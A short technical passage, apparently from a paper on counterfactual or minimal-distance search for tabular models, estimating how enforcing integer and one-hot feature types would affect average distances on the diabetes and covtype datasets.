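How much enforcing feature types would change the distances depends on the dataset. The diabetes data includes the number of pregnancies, which runs from 0 to 17, so one pregnancy is 0.059 after scaling. The average exact distance was 0.056, which is less than one pregnancy, but the search could change the count by a fraction. On covtype, 44 of the 54 columns belong to one-hot groups. If their thresholds are at 0.5, any row that needed to switch category would have a distance of at least 0.5. The average distance was 0.028, so at most about 6% of the rows could have needed a switch. The other solutions must have changed terrain measurements such as elevation, where 0.028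 is about 56 metres and rounding to a whole metre would rarely matter.
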